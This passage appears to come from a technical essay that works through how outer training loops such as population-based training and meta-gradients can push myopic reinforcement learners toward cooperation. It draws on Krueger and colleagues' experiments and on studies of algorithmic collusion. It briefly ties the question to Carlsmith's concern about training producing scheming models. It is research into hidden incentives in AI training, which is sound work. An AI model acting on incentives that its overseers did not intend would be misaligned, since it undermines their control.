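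Carlsmith doubts that outer loops are usually strong enough, since depending on the details they may exert "a much weaker degree of selection pressure" than inner loops driven by gradient descent. He also counts researchers who try several learning algorithms and keep the best one as a hazy outer loop, but considers its influence weak enough to ignore when estimating how likely training is to produce a scheming model. Ignoring it seems right when researchers compare finished runs, because they make perhaps a few dozen choices while the inner loop makes millions of updates.

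How much strength an outer loop needs, however, depends on the trade on offer. For general negative β, the required ratio of learning rates is

$$\frac{-\beta\,T}{(1+\beta)T-1}.$$

In Carlsmith's version of the game, the sacrifice is a tenth of the gain, which corresponds to β = −0.1. At T = 10, an outer learning rate just over one-eighth of the inner one is enough to teach the agent to make that sacrifice. In the standard game, where the sacrifice is half the gain, the outer learning rate has to be 1.25 times the inner one, or ten times as high. A weak outer loop can thus teach an agent to make sacrifices that are small relative to the gain and still leave it myopic about larger ones.

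In the standard game, where the sacrifice is half the gain, the outer learning rate has to be 1.25 times the inner one, or ten times as high. So a weak outer loop can train an agent to make sacrifices that are small relative to the gain, but leave it myopic about larger ones.

Treating q as fixed is reasonable when the inner loop learns slowly. With an inner learning rate of 0.01 and T = 10, the log-odds drift by only about 0.01 between outer steps. But with a rate of 1 and T = 100, an agent that starts at q = 0.5 cooperates only about 2% of the time by the next outer step. The factor q(1 − q) has fallen from 0.25 to about 0.02, so an outer step based on that policy is less than a tenth as large as it would be at q = 0.5.

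### Why longer intervals mean fewer and noisier outer steps

By these averages, a longer interval always helps the outer loop, but in practice it also makes the outer loop's updates less frequent and less reliable. A run of 10,000 inner steps contains 1,000 outer steps at T = 10 and 100 at T = 100.

The noise comes from the way REINFORCE assigns credit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that takes ten actions and reaches its goal. When REINFORCE uses the return of the whole episode, it makes all ten actions more likely, including any that did not help, because the return measures only how well the whole sequence went. An outer loop that weights every action by the same T-step sum has this problem too, and a longer window increases the number of actions whose effects it must separate.

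*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains how the noise in a policy-gradient estimate depends on episode length. The estimate contains a sum of T terms, one for each action, so if the return is only weakly related to individual actions, the variance grows nearly in proportion to T. Discounting reduces the noise by shortening the stretch of rewards that each action has to account for, and the paper credits this with much of the success on Atari games. But discounting also biases the estimate when actions have lasting effects. At the extreme, a base learner with γ = 0 has an estimate with little noise but no information about later reward. The outer loop recovers that information, but its own estimate is noisier.

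In the test game, the noise grows even faster than linearly in T, because the summed reward grows with the number of actions. The table gives the average change in the log-odds at q = 0.5, before multiplying by the learning rate, ± its standard deviation. The figures follow from the game's reward function and the plain REINFORCE update.

| | T = 10 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Inner loop, all updates in one interval | −1.25 ± 0.9 | −12.5 ± 2.8 |
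| Outer loop, one update | +1.0 ± 4.3 | +12.25 ± 126 |
| Outer loop, after subtracting the expected sum | +1.0 ± 1.7 | +12.25 ± 17.6 |

At T = 100, the two loops have almost equally strong average effects. But the inner loop's hundred updates nearly always add up to a push towards defection, while a single outer update is almost as likely to point in the wrong direction as the right one. More outer updates average out this noise. If q stayed at 0.5 for 10,000 steps, the outer updates would total about +1,000 ± 136 at T = 10 and +1,225 ± 1,260 at T = 100. Lengthening the interval tenfold raises the average total by less than a quarter but makes the noise about nine times as large.

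Subtracting the expected sum of rewards from the actual sum is a standard remedy that removes most of this noise. The random part of each outer update is then roughly proportional to the update's average size at both intervals, and the main drawback of a long interval is that it allows fewer updates.

An outer loop that uses evolution strategies, the method in the 2017 paper, avoids part of the problem. It makes random changes to a policy's parameters, measures the return of each changed policy, and moves the parameters towards the changes that did well. The estimate contains one random change for the whole run instead of a term for each action, so this source of noise does not grow with T. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026), which applies evolution strategies to language-model agents on long tasks, derives the same contrast but cautions that long tasks can still be harder for evolution strategies, since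 successes may become rare or the returns of different policies hard to tell apart. The comparison favours evolution strategies only when such difficulties are about equal for both methods. Even so, such an outer loop could use a much longer window than REINFORCE before noise overwhelmed it.

### REINFORCE in both loops

Krueger and colleagues tested the summed-reward argument by replacing PBT with REINFORCE as the outer loop, while keeping REINFORCE with γ = 0 as the inner loop. After every T steps (T = 1, 10 or 100), the outer loop adjusted the same policy parameter to increase the sum of the last T rewards. This design removes copying and competition between learners, so any cooperation has to come from summing rewards over more steps.

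Agents cooperated above the baseline rate only when T was greater than 1. At T = 1 they learned to defect faster than agents with no outer loop, as the calculation predicts, because both loops follow the same slope and their learning rates add. Context swapping again reduced cooperation substantially. These results are good evidence that the outer loop works through delayed reward, because cooperation disappears when the window is too short to include the benefit and falls sharply when the benefit goes to another learner. Krueger and colleagues conclude that sufficiently powerful meta-learning can reveal the incentive to cooperate without any feature specific to PBT.

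The experiment used intervals of 1 and 10, which lie on either side of the threshold, so it did not test the exact value. According to the calculation, the threshold is above T = 2, and close to it the outer learning rate has to be several times the inner one. Runs at T = 2, 3 and 5 would check this directly.

Average cooperation also stayed well below 1 at every interval, unlike in the PBT runs with short intervals. Some agents may have cooperated nearly always while others defected, or all of them may have cooperated some of the time. Krueger and colleagues do not establish which happened, but the shape of the reward makes a split more likely. Apart from the common factor q(1 − q), the average push does not depend on q, so an agent that starts moving in one direction should continue until it nearly always cooperates or nearly always defects.

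Differences in learning rates could produce such a split. Krueger and colleagues drew initial learning rates between 0.01 and 1, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If the outer learning rate were 0.1, for example, the average push would favour cooperation in agents whose inner loops learn slowly enough, which would be about 45% of all agents at T = 10 and 50% at T = 100.

Noise could also split the agents into some that almost always cooperate and some that almost always defect. With an outer learning rate of 0.1 and T = 100, a typical random update changes the log-odds by about 12.6, enough to make an undecided agent take the same action almost every time. An agent that cooperates gets a reward of 0 at every step, and plain REINFORCE makes no update when the reward is 0, so the agent would keep cooperating until it happened to defect. At those odds, that takes hundreds of thousands of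 steps on average. Plotting each agent's final probability of cooperating, instead of the average, would show whether the agents had split.

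## How selection and correlation produce cooperation without a longer horizon

A REINFORCE outer loop produces cooperation because it sums rewards over several steps, so the cooperation disappears at T = 1. When Krueger and colleagues used population-based training (PBT) instead, their agents cooperated even at T = 1. PBT scored each learner only on its reward at the last step of the interval, so nothing in the system added later rewards to earlier ones. But PBT compares whole learners, and a learner that usually cooperates has usually just cooperated, so it tends to be in the state where rewards are higher.

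### PBT with a one-step score

Krueger and colleagues trained populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners and varied the interval T. Each learner played the self-play-in-time game and updated its policy by REINFORCE with γ = 0. The learners almost never acted on the incentive to cooperate without PBT, but large populations often did with it. Cooperation required both a large population and a short interval, and its average level came close to 1 when the interval was short.

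Shortening the interval to one step weakened the REINFORCE outer loop but not PBT, which suggests that PBT does not work only by capturing more of the delayed reward.

A short interval T between interventions helps PBT because the inner loop has less time to undo each one. At a learning rate of 0.1, a learner following the average REINFORCE update takes about 270 steps to fall from 90% cooperation to 50%. PBT intervenes about 270 times in that period at T = 1, but only two or three times at T = 100.

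Krueger and colleagues attribute the effect of population size to outliers. A larger population is more likely to contain a learner that cooperates unusually often, which PBT can then copy. Because the starting parameters come from a normal distribution, we can calculate that the most cooperative starting learner typically cooperates about 82% of the time in a population of 10, 92% in a population of 100, and 96% in a population of 1,000. PBT can therefore select a cooperative policy already in the starting population and spread it faster than REINFORCE erodes it.

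This process depends on copying parameters, since tuning the learning rate alone could only delay defection. Tuning may still help because a cooperative policy lasts longer in a slow learner, so selecting cooperators may also select low learning rates.

Chance probably contributes to cooperation in small populations. Context swapping, which passes the benefit of each cooperative act to another learner, sharply reduced cooperation, but populations of 10 with T = 1 still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With so few learners and such frequent copying, one learner's policy can take over the population by chance, which is a reason to give more weight to results from larger populations.

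### Comparing actions and comparing policies

Krueger and colleagues suggest that PBT picks up a correlation between an agent's current policy and its current state. They describe this mechanism informally, but we can calculate its effect from the game's rewards.

Let s be the probability that the agent cooperated at the previous step, and q the probability that it cooperates now. Its expected reward is

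$$\bar r = s - \tfrac12 q - \tfrac12.$$

REINFORCE with γ = 0 in effect estimates how this reward changes with q while s stays fixed, because the previous action has already happened. The slope is −1/2, so the update favours defection.

PBT compares different learners. If each has kept the same policy for at least two steps, its previous action came from that policy too, so s = q. Substituting this gives

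$$\bar r = q - \tfrac12 q - \tfrac12 = -\tfrac12(1-q),$$

which has a slope of +1/2. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 at the scored step, and one that always defects gets −1/2. The cooperator would get 1/2 if it defected at that step, but PBT never makes that comparison.

If cooperating changes the current reward by β, the slope is β when the state is fixed and 1 + β across settled policies. A gradient step therefore favours cooperation only when β is above 0, while selection among settled policies favours it whenever β is above −1, so the two disagree when β is between −1 and 0. An outer loop that sums rewards over an infinitely long window also favours cooperation whenever β is above −1. PBT can thus favour the same policies as an optimiser with no discounting, even though it looks at only a single step.

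The benefit of cooperating can also take much longer to arrive. An outer loop that sums rewards favours cooperation only if its window is more than twice as long as the delay. An outer loop that compares settled policies does not need such a long window. If the delay is 50 steps, a learner that has cooperated for the past 50 steps is already receiving the benefit of what it did 50 steps ago. But each learner must keep its policy for at least as long as the delay. Frequent copying interferes with this, because a copy takes over the environment of the learner it replaces, so its first scores reflect what that learner did.

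PBT ranks individual rewards instead of averaging them. Among learners with settled policies, this can be neutral but never favours defection. The highest reward, 1/2, goes to a learner that defects just after cooperating, and the lowest, −1, goes to one that cooperates just after defecting. A learner with a settled policy gets each of these rewards with probability q(1 − q), so being copied for a reward of 1/2 and being replaced for a reward of −1 cancel on average. If fewer than 20% of learners get 1/2, some of the copied learners must have a reward of 0, which has probability q², and some of the replaced ones must have −1/2, which has probability (1 − q)². This selection favours learners with higher q.

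Ofer's algorithm, which keeps a model after a success and randomises it after a failure, produces cooperation for the same reason. Both methods keep or discard a policy according to a reward that the policy's earlier actions helped produce, although neither credits an action with the reward it brings later.

One could test this explanation directly by tossing a coin to set the previous action just before PBT scores each learner. The state would then carry no information about the policy, the slope of the score would be −1/2, and cooperation at T = 1 should disappear. Context swapping has a similar effect and reduced cooperation, which supports the explanation.

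### A population of five learners

Krueger and colleagues use an example with five learners and no inner loop to show how PBT can sustain cooperation at T = 1. All five always cooperate until one of them, A1, switches to defection. After each step, PBT replaces the worst learner with a copy of the best. Krueger and colleagues conclude that PBT copies the defector to a second learner and then back again, in a repeating cycle.

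The first two steps follow from the rewards, but the cycle does not repeat. The table gives each learner's action (C for cooperate, D for defect) and reward, with ties broken in favour of the copies in their example.

| Step | A1 | A2 | A3, A4, A5 | What PBT does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, 1/2 | C, 0 | C, 0 | Copies A1 to A2 |
| 2 | D, −1/2 | D, 1/2 | C, 0 | Copies A2 to A1, which changes nothing |
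| 3 | D, −1/2 | D, −1/2 | C, 0 | Copies a cooperator to A1 |
| 4 | C, −1 | D, −1/2 | C, 0 | Copies a cooperator to A1, which changes nothing |
| 5 | C, 0 | D, −1/2 | C, 0 | Copies a cooperator to A2 |
| 6 | C, 0 | C, −1 | C, 0 | Copies a cooperator to A2, which changes nothing |
| 7 | C, 0 | C, 0 | C, 0 | All learners now have the same policy |

A defector has an advantage only on its first step in an environment where the previous learner cooperated. A2 gets 1/2 at step 2 because its environment still reflects its own earlier cooperation. At step 3, both defectors face the results of their own defection, and the cooperators overtake them. Selection removes the defectors completely, so the example supports a stronger conclusion than the one Krueger and colleagues draw.

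The same process works from a much less favourable start. Suppose 50 of 100 learners always cooperate, 50 always defect, and half of each group starts in the good state. At the first step, the worst 20 learners are all cooperators that started in the bad state, and the best 20 are all defectors that started in the good state, so PBT raises the number of defectors to 70. But the defectors are soon all in the bad state because of their own past defection. PBT replaces 20 of them with cooperators after the third step, another 20 after each of the fifth and seventh, and the last ten after the ninth.

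These examples leave out the inner loop, which keeps turning cooperators into defectors. They also assume deterministic policies, while the learners in the experiment have stochastic ones. But they show that a one-step score can move a population towards cooperation even if no learner makes a useful update of its own.

### The supervised test

Krueger and colleagues found the same effect in their prediction test. In this test, predicting more than 0.5 for the second number increases the error at the current step but removes the first number's variance at the next step. PBT scored each model on its squared error at the last step of the interval. Unlike the baseline model, large populations trained with PBT often moved the second prediction above 0.5.

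The two comparisons favour different predictions here as well. For a fixed state, predicting zero gives the smallest expected error, so the average gradient step always moves the prediction toward zero. A model that has settled on zero has an expected error of 1 + σ², where σ² and 1 are the variances of the first and second numbers. A model that has settled just above 0.5 has an expected error of just over 1.25. Selection therefore favours the higher prediction if σ² is above about 0.25, even though that model would do better at the scored step by predicting zero.

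In the reinforcement-learning game, each small increase in cooperation raises a settled learner's average reward. In the supervised test, however, raising the prediction from 0 to 0.4 only adds error, because the benefit begins at 0.5. PBT therefore can't improve these models gradually and depends heavily on outliers that cross the threshold.

The only random changes PBT makes are to the learning rates, so a model has to start above the threshold or cross it through noise in its own updates. In the simplest form of gradient descent on squared error, a model with a learning rate of 0.1 fluctuates enough to predict more than 0.5 on about one step in fifteen. At a rate of 0.01 it almost never does. Krueger and colleagues give a learning rate of 0.001 for the baseline model, but also say they drew initial rates between 0.01 and 1 for all their experiments. The range matters for interpreting this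 test, since the baseline may pass partly because it never comes near the threshold.

### Q-learning without an outer loop

If correlation between policy and state can produce cooperation, an outer loop may not be necessary. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a single Q-learner in the self-play-in-time game, again with γ = 0. The agent did not observe its previous action, so it kept only two estimates, Q(C) for cooperating and Q(D) for defecting. Each was the average of all rewards the agent had received when it took that action. The agent acted randomly with probability ε = 0.1.

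A random choice picks the other action half the time, so an agent that favours cooperation cooperates at 95% of steps. If it did so for long enough, its estimates would approach the following values:

$$Q(C) = 0.95 \times 0 + 0.05 \times (-1) = -0.05,$$
$$Q(D) = 0.95 \times \tfrac12 + 0.05 \times (-\tfrac12) = 0.45.$$

The same calculation for an agent that favours defection gives the second row of this table.

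| Action the agent favours | Q(C) approaches | Q(D) approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Defection | −0.95 | −0.45 |

Defection yields 1/2 more than cooperation in both rows. An agent that favours defection can therefore continue indefinitely, since its estimates rank defection higher, but one that favours cooperation would eventually discover the difference and switch. We would expect every run to end in defection.

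But in 10 of the 30 runs, the agent ended up cooperating most of the time. In these runs, Q(C) and Q(D) both stayed around −0.07, which matches neither row. In the other 20, Q(C) was about −0.92 and Q(D) about −0.45, close to the second row.

The estimates stay close to each other in the cooperative runs because the agent keeps switching between the two actions. While Q(C) is higher, the agent mostly cooperates, and its occasional random defections usually earn 1/2. This gradually raises Q(D) until it overtakes Q(C), when the agent starts to defect. Its first defection after cooperating earns 1/2, but each one after that earns −1/2, so Q(D) soon falls back below Q(C). Q(C) hardly changes during this short period because the agent rarely cooperates, and the agent returns to cooperation before it has learned how poorly cooperation does after a defection.

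The reported numbers fit this explanation. Let a be the fraction of cooperative actions that follow cooperation, and d the fraction of defections that follow cooperation. The average rewards are then

$$Q(C) = a - 1, \qquad Q(D) = d - \tfrac12.$$

The two estimates are equal only when a is larger than d by 1/2. If both estimates are −0.07, then a is 0.93 and d is 0.43, so defections come in runs that average 1/0.43, or about 2.3, steps. Purely random defections by a cooperative agent would almost always occur alone. Here, many defections follow other defections, which lowers Q(D) far below 0.45.

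We can also calculate how often such an agent cooperates from its average reward. In the long run, that average is minus half the frequency of defection, whatever order the actions come in. An average of −0.07 therefore implies 14% defection and 86% cooperation. Krueger and colleagues report 80–90% cooperation in three of the five runs they show in most detail.

Krueger and colleagues gave each agent one artificial memory of defecting after a defection, with a reward of −1/2, and set its starting state to cooperation. Without this kind of start, the agent always learned to defect. The artificial memory makes defection look poor from the beginning, and the starting state means that an agent that cooperates immediately gets 0 instead of −1. Without these advantages, an agent that defects early will probably get −1 when it first cooperates. It then has little reason to cooperate again, and when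 it does so at random, it has mostly just defected.

The main runs lasted 3,000 steps. Krueger and colleagues extended some to 50,000 steps and still saw persistent cooperation, though they did not prove that it lasts forever. The longer runs are weaker evidence of permanence than their length suggests, because each estimate averages all past rewards. Each new reward therefore changes the estimate less as the run continues, which would also slow any drift towards defection.

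This kind of cooperation depends on the agent not seeing its previous action. If the agent could see it, it would keep separate estimates for each state, and defection would be better by 1/2 in both. With enough experience, Q-learning with γ = 0 would then defect. Selection among settled policies would favor cooperation even if the agent could see the state, because an agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −1/2.

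Cooperation also depends on the learning rule. REINFORCE with γ = 0 and Q-learning both ignore later rewards, and both receive higher rewards while the agent is cooperating. REINFORCE weights the two actions so that this advantage cancels on average. Q-learning averages the rewards for each action without correcting for when the agent took it, so it can credit the current choice to cooperate with the benefit of past cooperation.

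### Two learners playing each other

In the self-play-in-time game, the correlation arises easily because both actions come from the same agent. Economists have studied whether it can also arise between separate learners, since pricing algorithms that cooperate can keep prices high.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, analysed two Q-learners with no memory of past play. Each player has two dollars and chooses whether to put them into a shared pool, which is multiplied by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and split equally. Each gets 2g if both contribute and 2 if neither does. If only one contributes, that player gets g and the other gets 2 + g. Each player always earns more by keeping the money, although both earn more if both contribute than if neither does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

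In their simulations, the learners defected when g was low. When g was higher, they cooperated most of the time, with recurring periods of defection. Banchio and Mantegazza call the cause spontaneous coupling. One player discovers that defection earns more reward and starts defecting, and the other soon follows. Mutual defection quickly lowers both players' estimates for defection, while their estimates for cooperation remain high because neither tries it often. Both then return to cooperation at nearly the same time, without learning how badly it does against a defector. The process is the same as in the single Q-learner, except that another player replaces the agent's past self.

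Subtracting g from every payoff, dividing by g and then subtracting 1 turns Banchio and Mantegazza's game with g = 4/3 into the reward table of the self-play-in-time game. Their results can therefore be applied to the experiment by Krueger and colleagues.

Banchio and Mantegazza approximate learning by its average movement in continuous time and assume that both players start with the same estimates. Cooperative cycles are then possible if the exploration rate ε is below

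$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}.$$

This threshold is about 29% at g = 4/3, well above the 10% that Krueger and colleagues used. At ε = 0.1, the approximation predicts about 89% cooperation, with both estimates at −0.053 in the units of the test game. The single Q-learner had estimates of about −0.07, which correspond to 86% cooperation. This close agreement is good evidence that the same mechanism is operating. Running the single-agent test with ε above 0.3 would test this further, since the cooperative runs should then disappear. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) restates the threshold result and uses simulations to extend the analysis to players with different exploration rates.

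Banchio and Mantegazza describe their learners as myopic, but their prisoner's dilemma simulations used γ = 0.9. This matters less than it might seem because the players have no memory. Each player has only one estimate per action, and the discounted future value in the update is the same whichever action the player has just taken. That value therefore can't credit cooperation for a better response from the other player later.

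They also analysed a pricing game with γ = 0, based on earlier simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes. Two firms choose a price of 0.5 or 2. Each earns 1 if both choose the high price and 5/8 if both choose the low one. A firm that undercuts its rival earns 1.25, and the rival earns nothing. The firms can settle at either price, depending on their starting estimates. At the high price, a firm that hardly ever tries undercutting may never correct its low estimate of what undercutting earns.

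Coupling disappears if, at every step, a learner also updates its estimate for the action it did not take, using the reward that action would have brought against the same opponent. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that such a learner adopts the dominant action, the one that gives more reward whatever the other player does. In the self-play-in-time game, the same change would make Q(D) exceed Q(C) by 1/2 at every comparison. A developer who wants Q-learning to remain myopic could therefore use this update where the reward for the other action is known.

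Other economists also trace apparent collusion to poor exploration. Abada and Lambin, in *Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it may come from imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated algorithms. *Less than meets the eye* (2024) attributes it to players experimenting at the same time and adjusting their estimates slowly, and reports that it can emerge quickly even without memory. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that firms can become locked into high prices with positive probability. The proof uses the case where every firm charges the high price throughout the exploration period, so none learns that undercutting is profitable. The same argument applies to the competitive price, so incomplete exploration doesn't always favour cooperation.

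Q-learners can also cooperate through a different process, by learning to respond to each other's past actions. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied learners that remember the previous round and share one table of estimates. If the starting estimates are optimistic enough, these learners can learn a strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates after both players chose the same action and defects otherwise. A player who defects against Pavlov gains in that round but faces mutual defection in the next. This deters defection only if γ is greater than the gain from defecting divided by the loss from mutual defection. A learner with γ = 0 cannot meet this condition, so any cooperation it shows must come from something else, such as coupling.

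The main challenge to the coupling account is that the cooperation may not last. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, analyse Q-learners without memory in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. They keep the size of each update fixed, whereas Banchio and Mantegazza let it shrink towards zero. They prove that if exploration continues but becomes rare, the only stable long-run outcome is mutual defection. Reaching it can take a very long time, so simulations may stop while the players are still cooperating.

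Their simulations also show that the discount factor matters more than the continuous-time approximation predicts. At ε = 0.1, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.01 greatly reduced cooperation for values of g up to 1.6, a range that includes the payoffs of the self-play-in-time game. Xu and Zhao attribute this to the discounted value of the best action, which Q-learning includes in every update unless γ = 0. When a player tries a poor action, this term can raise that action's estimate again and delay the move to defection.

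Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, also finds that cooperation depends on the details of the learning rule. For a class of algorithms that includes Q-learning without memory, he derives a formula that uses the payoffs and the learning rate to determine whether players end up cooperating or defecting as their experimentation dies out. According to Chica and colleagues' summary, one common exploration rule allows cooperation only if learning is fast enough.

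The economics literature confirms that correlated estimates can produce cooperation between two players, but gives less reason to expect that cooperation to last when γ is near zero. Xu and Zhao trace the failure of the approximation to random differences between the players' estimates, which build up until play falls into mutual defection and rarely escapes. A single agent playing against its own past actions has only one set of estimates, so it cannot lose cooperation in this way. This may explain why Krueger and colleagues saw persistent cooperation with γ = 0 at payoffs where two separate learners cooperate much less. Running their experiment with two Q-learners and the same settings otherwise would show how much of the cooperation depends on the agent being its own opponent.

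## When an outer loop sets the discount factor or the reward

Population-based training (PBT) can spread a cooperative policy that no base learner would have found by itself. Other outer loops change only the inner loop's settings, such as its discount factor, learning rate or reward, and not the policy's parameters. They can make an agent far-sighted only if changing one of these settings changes which action the inner loop reinforces.

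### How a meta-gradient changes γ

Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, tuned γ with a meta-gradient, which is the derivative of an outer objective with respect to a setting of the inner loop. Their method repeats four steps throughout a single training run:

1. The inner loop uses the current γ to update the policy's parameters from θ to θ′.
2. The program calculates how θ′ would have differed if γ had been slightly higher.
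3. It tests the updated policy on a further sample of experience and calculates how a small change in θ′ would affect the outer objective, a return with its own fixed discount factor γ′.
4. It multiplies the two derivatives and moves γ in the direction that raises the outer objective.

If the third step used the current γ instead of a fixed γ′, the outer loop could raise its score just by changing the weight on future rewards.

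In the self-play-in-time game, we can follow these steps by hand. Let q be the probability of cooperating and θ its log-odds. With discount factor γ, one REINFORCE update changes θ by α q(1 − q)(γ − 1/2) on average, so a slightly higher γ always moves θ′ towards cooperation. The slope of the outer objective has the same form, with γ′ in place of γ. For small updates, the meta-gradient is therefore

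$$\frac{dJ}{d\gamma} \approx \alpha\,\big[q(1-q)\big]^2\left(\gamma' - \tfrac12\right).$$

Whether the outer loop raises or lowers the agent's discount factor γ depends only on γ′, the discount factor in the outer objective. With γ′ = 0.99, the outer loop raises γ from any starting value, but the inner loop still trains the agent to defect until γ passes 1/2. With γ′ = 0.4, the outer loop lowers γ.

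A learner that starts at γ = 0 may stop cooperating before γ gets that far. As q approaches zero, so does the meta-gradient, and γ almost stops moving. If the outer learning rate is $\alpha_{\text{out}}$, then by the time γ has risen from 0 to 1/2, the probability of cooperating has fallen by

$$\frac{1}{8\,\alpha_{\text{out}}\left(\gamma' - \tfrac12\right)}.$$

An agent that starts at q = 0.5 with γ′ = 0.99 therefore needs an outer learning rate above about 0.51. With a rate of 0.1, cooperation approaches zero while γ levels off near 0.05.

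The inner learning rate does not appear in this result because a faster inner loop makes the agent defect sooner but also enlarges the meta-gradient by the same factor. When the outer loop adjusts the policy directly instead, a faster inner loop only makes the outer loop's task harder.

A meta-gradient on the learning rate alone can still only slow or stop the agent's shift toward defection. With γ = 0, γ′ = 0.99, and both learning rates starting at 0.1, an agent that starts at q = 0.5 ends up cooperating about 40% of the time if the outer loop can reduce α to zero.

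Xu and colleagues keep γ between 0 and 1 by writing it as a logistic function of an unrestricted number. If a developer instead capped γ below 1/2, no meta-gradient on γ could produce cooperation in the standard game. The cap would have to be lower in games where the sacrifice is smaller relative to the gain.

### Outer loops that shorten the horizon

An outer loop with a long horizon can still set a shorter one for the inner loop. Xu and colleagues give the example of a ten-step chain in which a small reliable reward of 0.1 alternates with a random reward that averages zero. The learner has to predict the total reward. The outer loop, with γ′ = 1, can set a different discount factor for each state. It set high values where the reliable reward arrived and low values where the next reward was random, because counting the random rewards only made the learner's estimates noisier.

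They also tested the method on 57 Atari games with agents that were already far-sighted. Each game started from a position taken from human play, and scores are medians across games, as percentages of human performance. Tuning γ with meta-gradients raised the score from 144% to 233% when the fixed γ and γ′ were both 0.99, and from 212% to 268% when they were both 0.995. Much of the gain from 144% to 268% could therefore be achieved by choosing the better fixed value by hand. The results show that meta-gradients on γ work at scale, but they don't establish whether the method can help a learner whose γ starts at zero.

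The outer loop can also shorten the horizon by mistake. Many reinforcement learners train a critic, a component that predicts the return from each state, so that they need not wait for all the later rewards. The inner loop's critic predicts returns discounted by γ, while the outer objective needs returns discounted by γ′. Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre (2022), in *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function*, point out that existing methods used the inner critic for both. The outer loop's estimate of an action's value then becomes

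$$r + \gamma'\, V_{\gamma}(s'),$$

where $V_\gamma(s')$ is the inner critic's prediction for the next state. The outer discount factor γ′ applies to a single step, and γ applies to every step after that. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or 1.1 in ten steps. With γ′ = 1, the later reward should win. But if γ = 0.95, the outer loop values it at only 1.1 × 0.95⁹, or about 0.69, and so prefers the immediate reward.

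Bonnet and colleagues tested this in a discounting chain, a simple environment where the agent's first action has consequences much later. They started γ at 0.95, deliberately too low for the best policy, kept it between 0.9 and 1, and set γ′ = 1. They also gave the learners exact values instead of a trained critic's predictions, so that any failure would come from the wrong discount factor. In the standard version, the outer loop pushed γ down and the agents settled on the myopic policy. With a separate value function for γ′, γ rose and the agents solved the task.

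The repair adds a second output to the critic's network and trains it to predict returns discounted by γ′. Bonnet and colleagues tested it in the game Snake, where the snake has to plan its path to avoid running into itself, and started γ at 0.8. Agents reached the maximum return with or without the repair, but γ rose faster with it. The bias therefore does not always prevent an agent from reaching the maximum return, even when γ starts well below the value the task requires.

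We can see when it becomes fatal by delaying the benefit in the self-play-in-time game. Suppose the benefit of cooperating arrives after d steps and the critic sees enough past actions to predict it. The outer loop then values an act of cooperation at

$$-\tfrac12 + \gamma'\gamma^{\,d-1}.$$

In the original game, d = 1 and the error disappears. With d = 2 and γ′ = 1, the outer loop raises γ if it starts above 1/2 and lowers it towards zero if it starts below. A learner that starts at 0.6 eventually favours cooperation, which at this delay requires γ² > 1/2, or γ above about 0.71.

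Even with a correct outer value function, a learner that starts at exactly γ = 0 gets no meta-gradient from a benefit delayed by two or more steps. The inner loop gives a benefit delayed by d steps a weight of $\gamma^d$, whose derivative, $d\gamma^{d-1}$, is zero at γ = 0 when d is 2 or more. At γ = 0.1, the derivative is a hundred million times smaller for a delay of ten steps than for a delay of one step. A meta-gradient that follows only one update can therefore easily miss a distant benefit that would have justified a high γ.

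### Looking only a few updates ahead

An outer loop has two horizons. One is how far into the future its objective counts rewards, and the other is how many inner updates happen before it measures the result. *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026) calls an outer loss myopic if it is computed after only one inner update, even though the agent being trained may plan ahead.

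In the self-play-in-time game, raising γ makes the next policy more cooperative, so the benefit appears after a single update. Other settings help only after many updates. Wu and colleagues use a noisy cost function, steep in some directions and shallow in others, to explain why short lookahead favours low learning rates. Lowering the learning rate reduces random movement along the steep directions, so the loss falls at once. But the learner then makes hardly any progress along the shallow directions, where the larger long-term gain lies. The bias requires both noise and uneven steepness. If either is missing, the best learning rate for the next step is also the best for the long run.

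A short lookahead could bias γ downwards in a similar way. Xu and colleagues note that many algorithms converge faster with lower discount factors, but that too low a factor leads to a poor final policy. An outer loop that measures only the first few updates could therefore choose a low γ because it speeds up early progress.

Following more updates takes a lot of computation, since the program has to differentiate through all of them. *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* (Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to look further ahead without differentiating through the extra updates. After K inner updates, the program makes L more, the last of which uses the ordinary objective. It treats the resulting policy as a fixed target and adjusts the inner loop's settings so that the first K updates produce a policy closer to it.

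"Bootstrapped Meta-Learning" tested its method in a grid with two objects, one worth 1 and the other −1, whose values swapped every 100,000 steps. An agent that became too certain of the better object was slow to notice a swap, so the outer loop set the size of a bonus that kept the agent's behaviour varied. Ordinary meta-gradients did not clearly improve when they followed more updates. The bootstrapped version did improve, although looking too far ahead slowed its response to changes.

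On the 57 Atari games, Flennerhag and colleagues compared their method with a strong agent that already used meta-gradients to tune γ and other settings. The median score rose from about 350% of human performance to 610%. They attribute only about 30% of the improvement to the longer lookahead and the rest to changes in how the program measured and approached the target, so most of the gain is not evidence about horizons.

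Short lookahead remained a problem in 2026. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) studies outer loops that train small neural networks to replace hand-designed optimisers. These outer loops usually start every inner run from random parameters, so they spend much of their time on early training and little on the late stages, where learned optimisers often fail. Huang and colleagues save the inner learner's state at its lowest loss and start many later runs from there. They perturb the optimiser's parameters and measure the losses over segments of 50 steps, rather than differentiating through the whole run. They also carry the accumulated perturbations from one segment to the next, which removes the bias from cutting the run into pieces.

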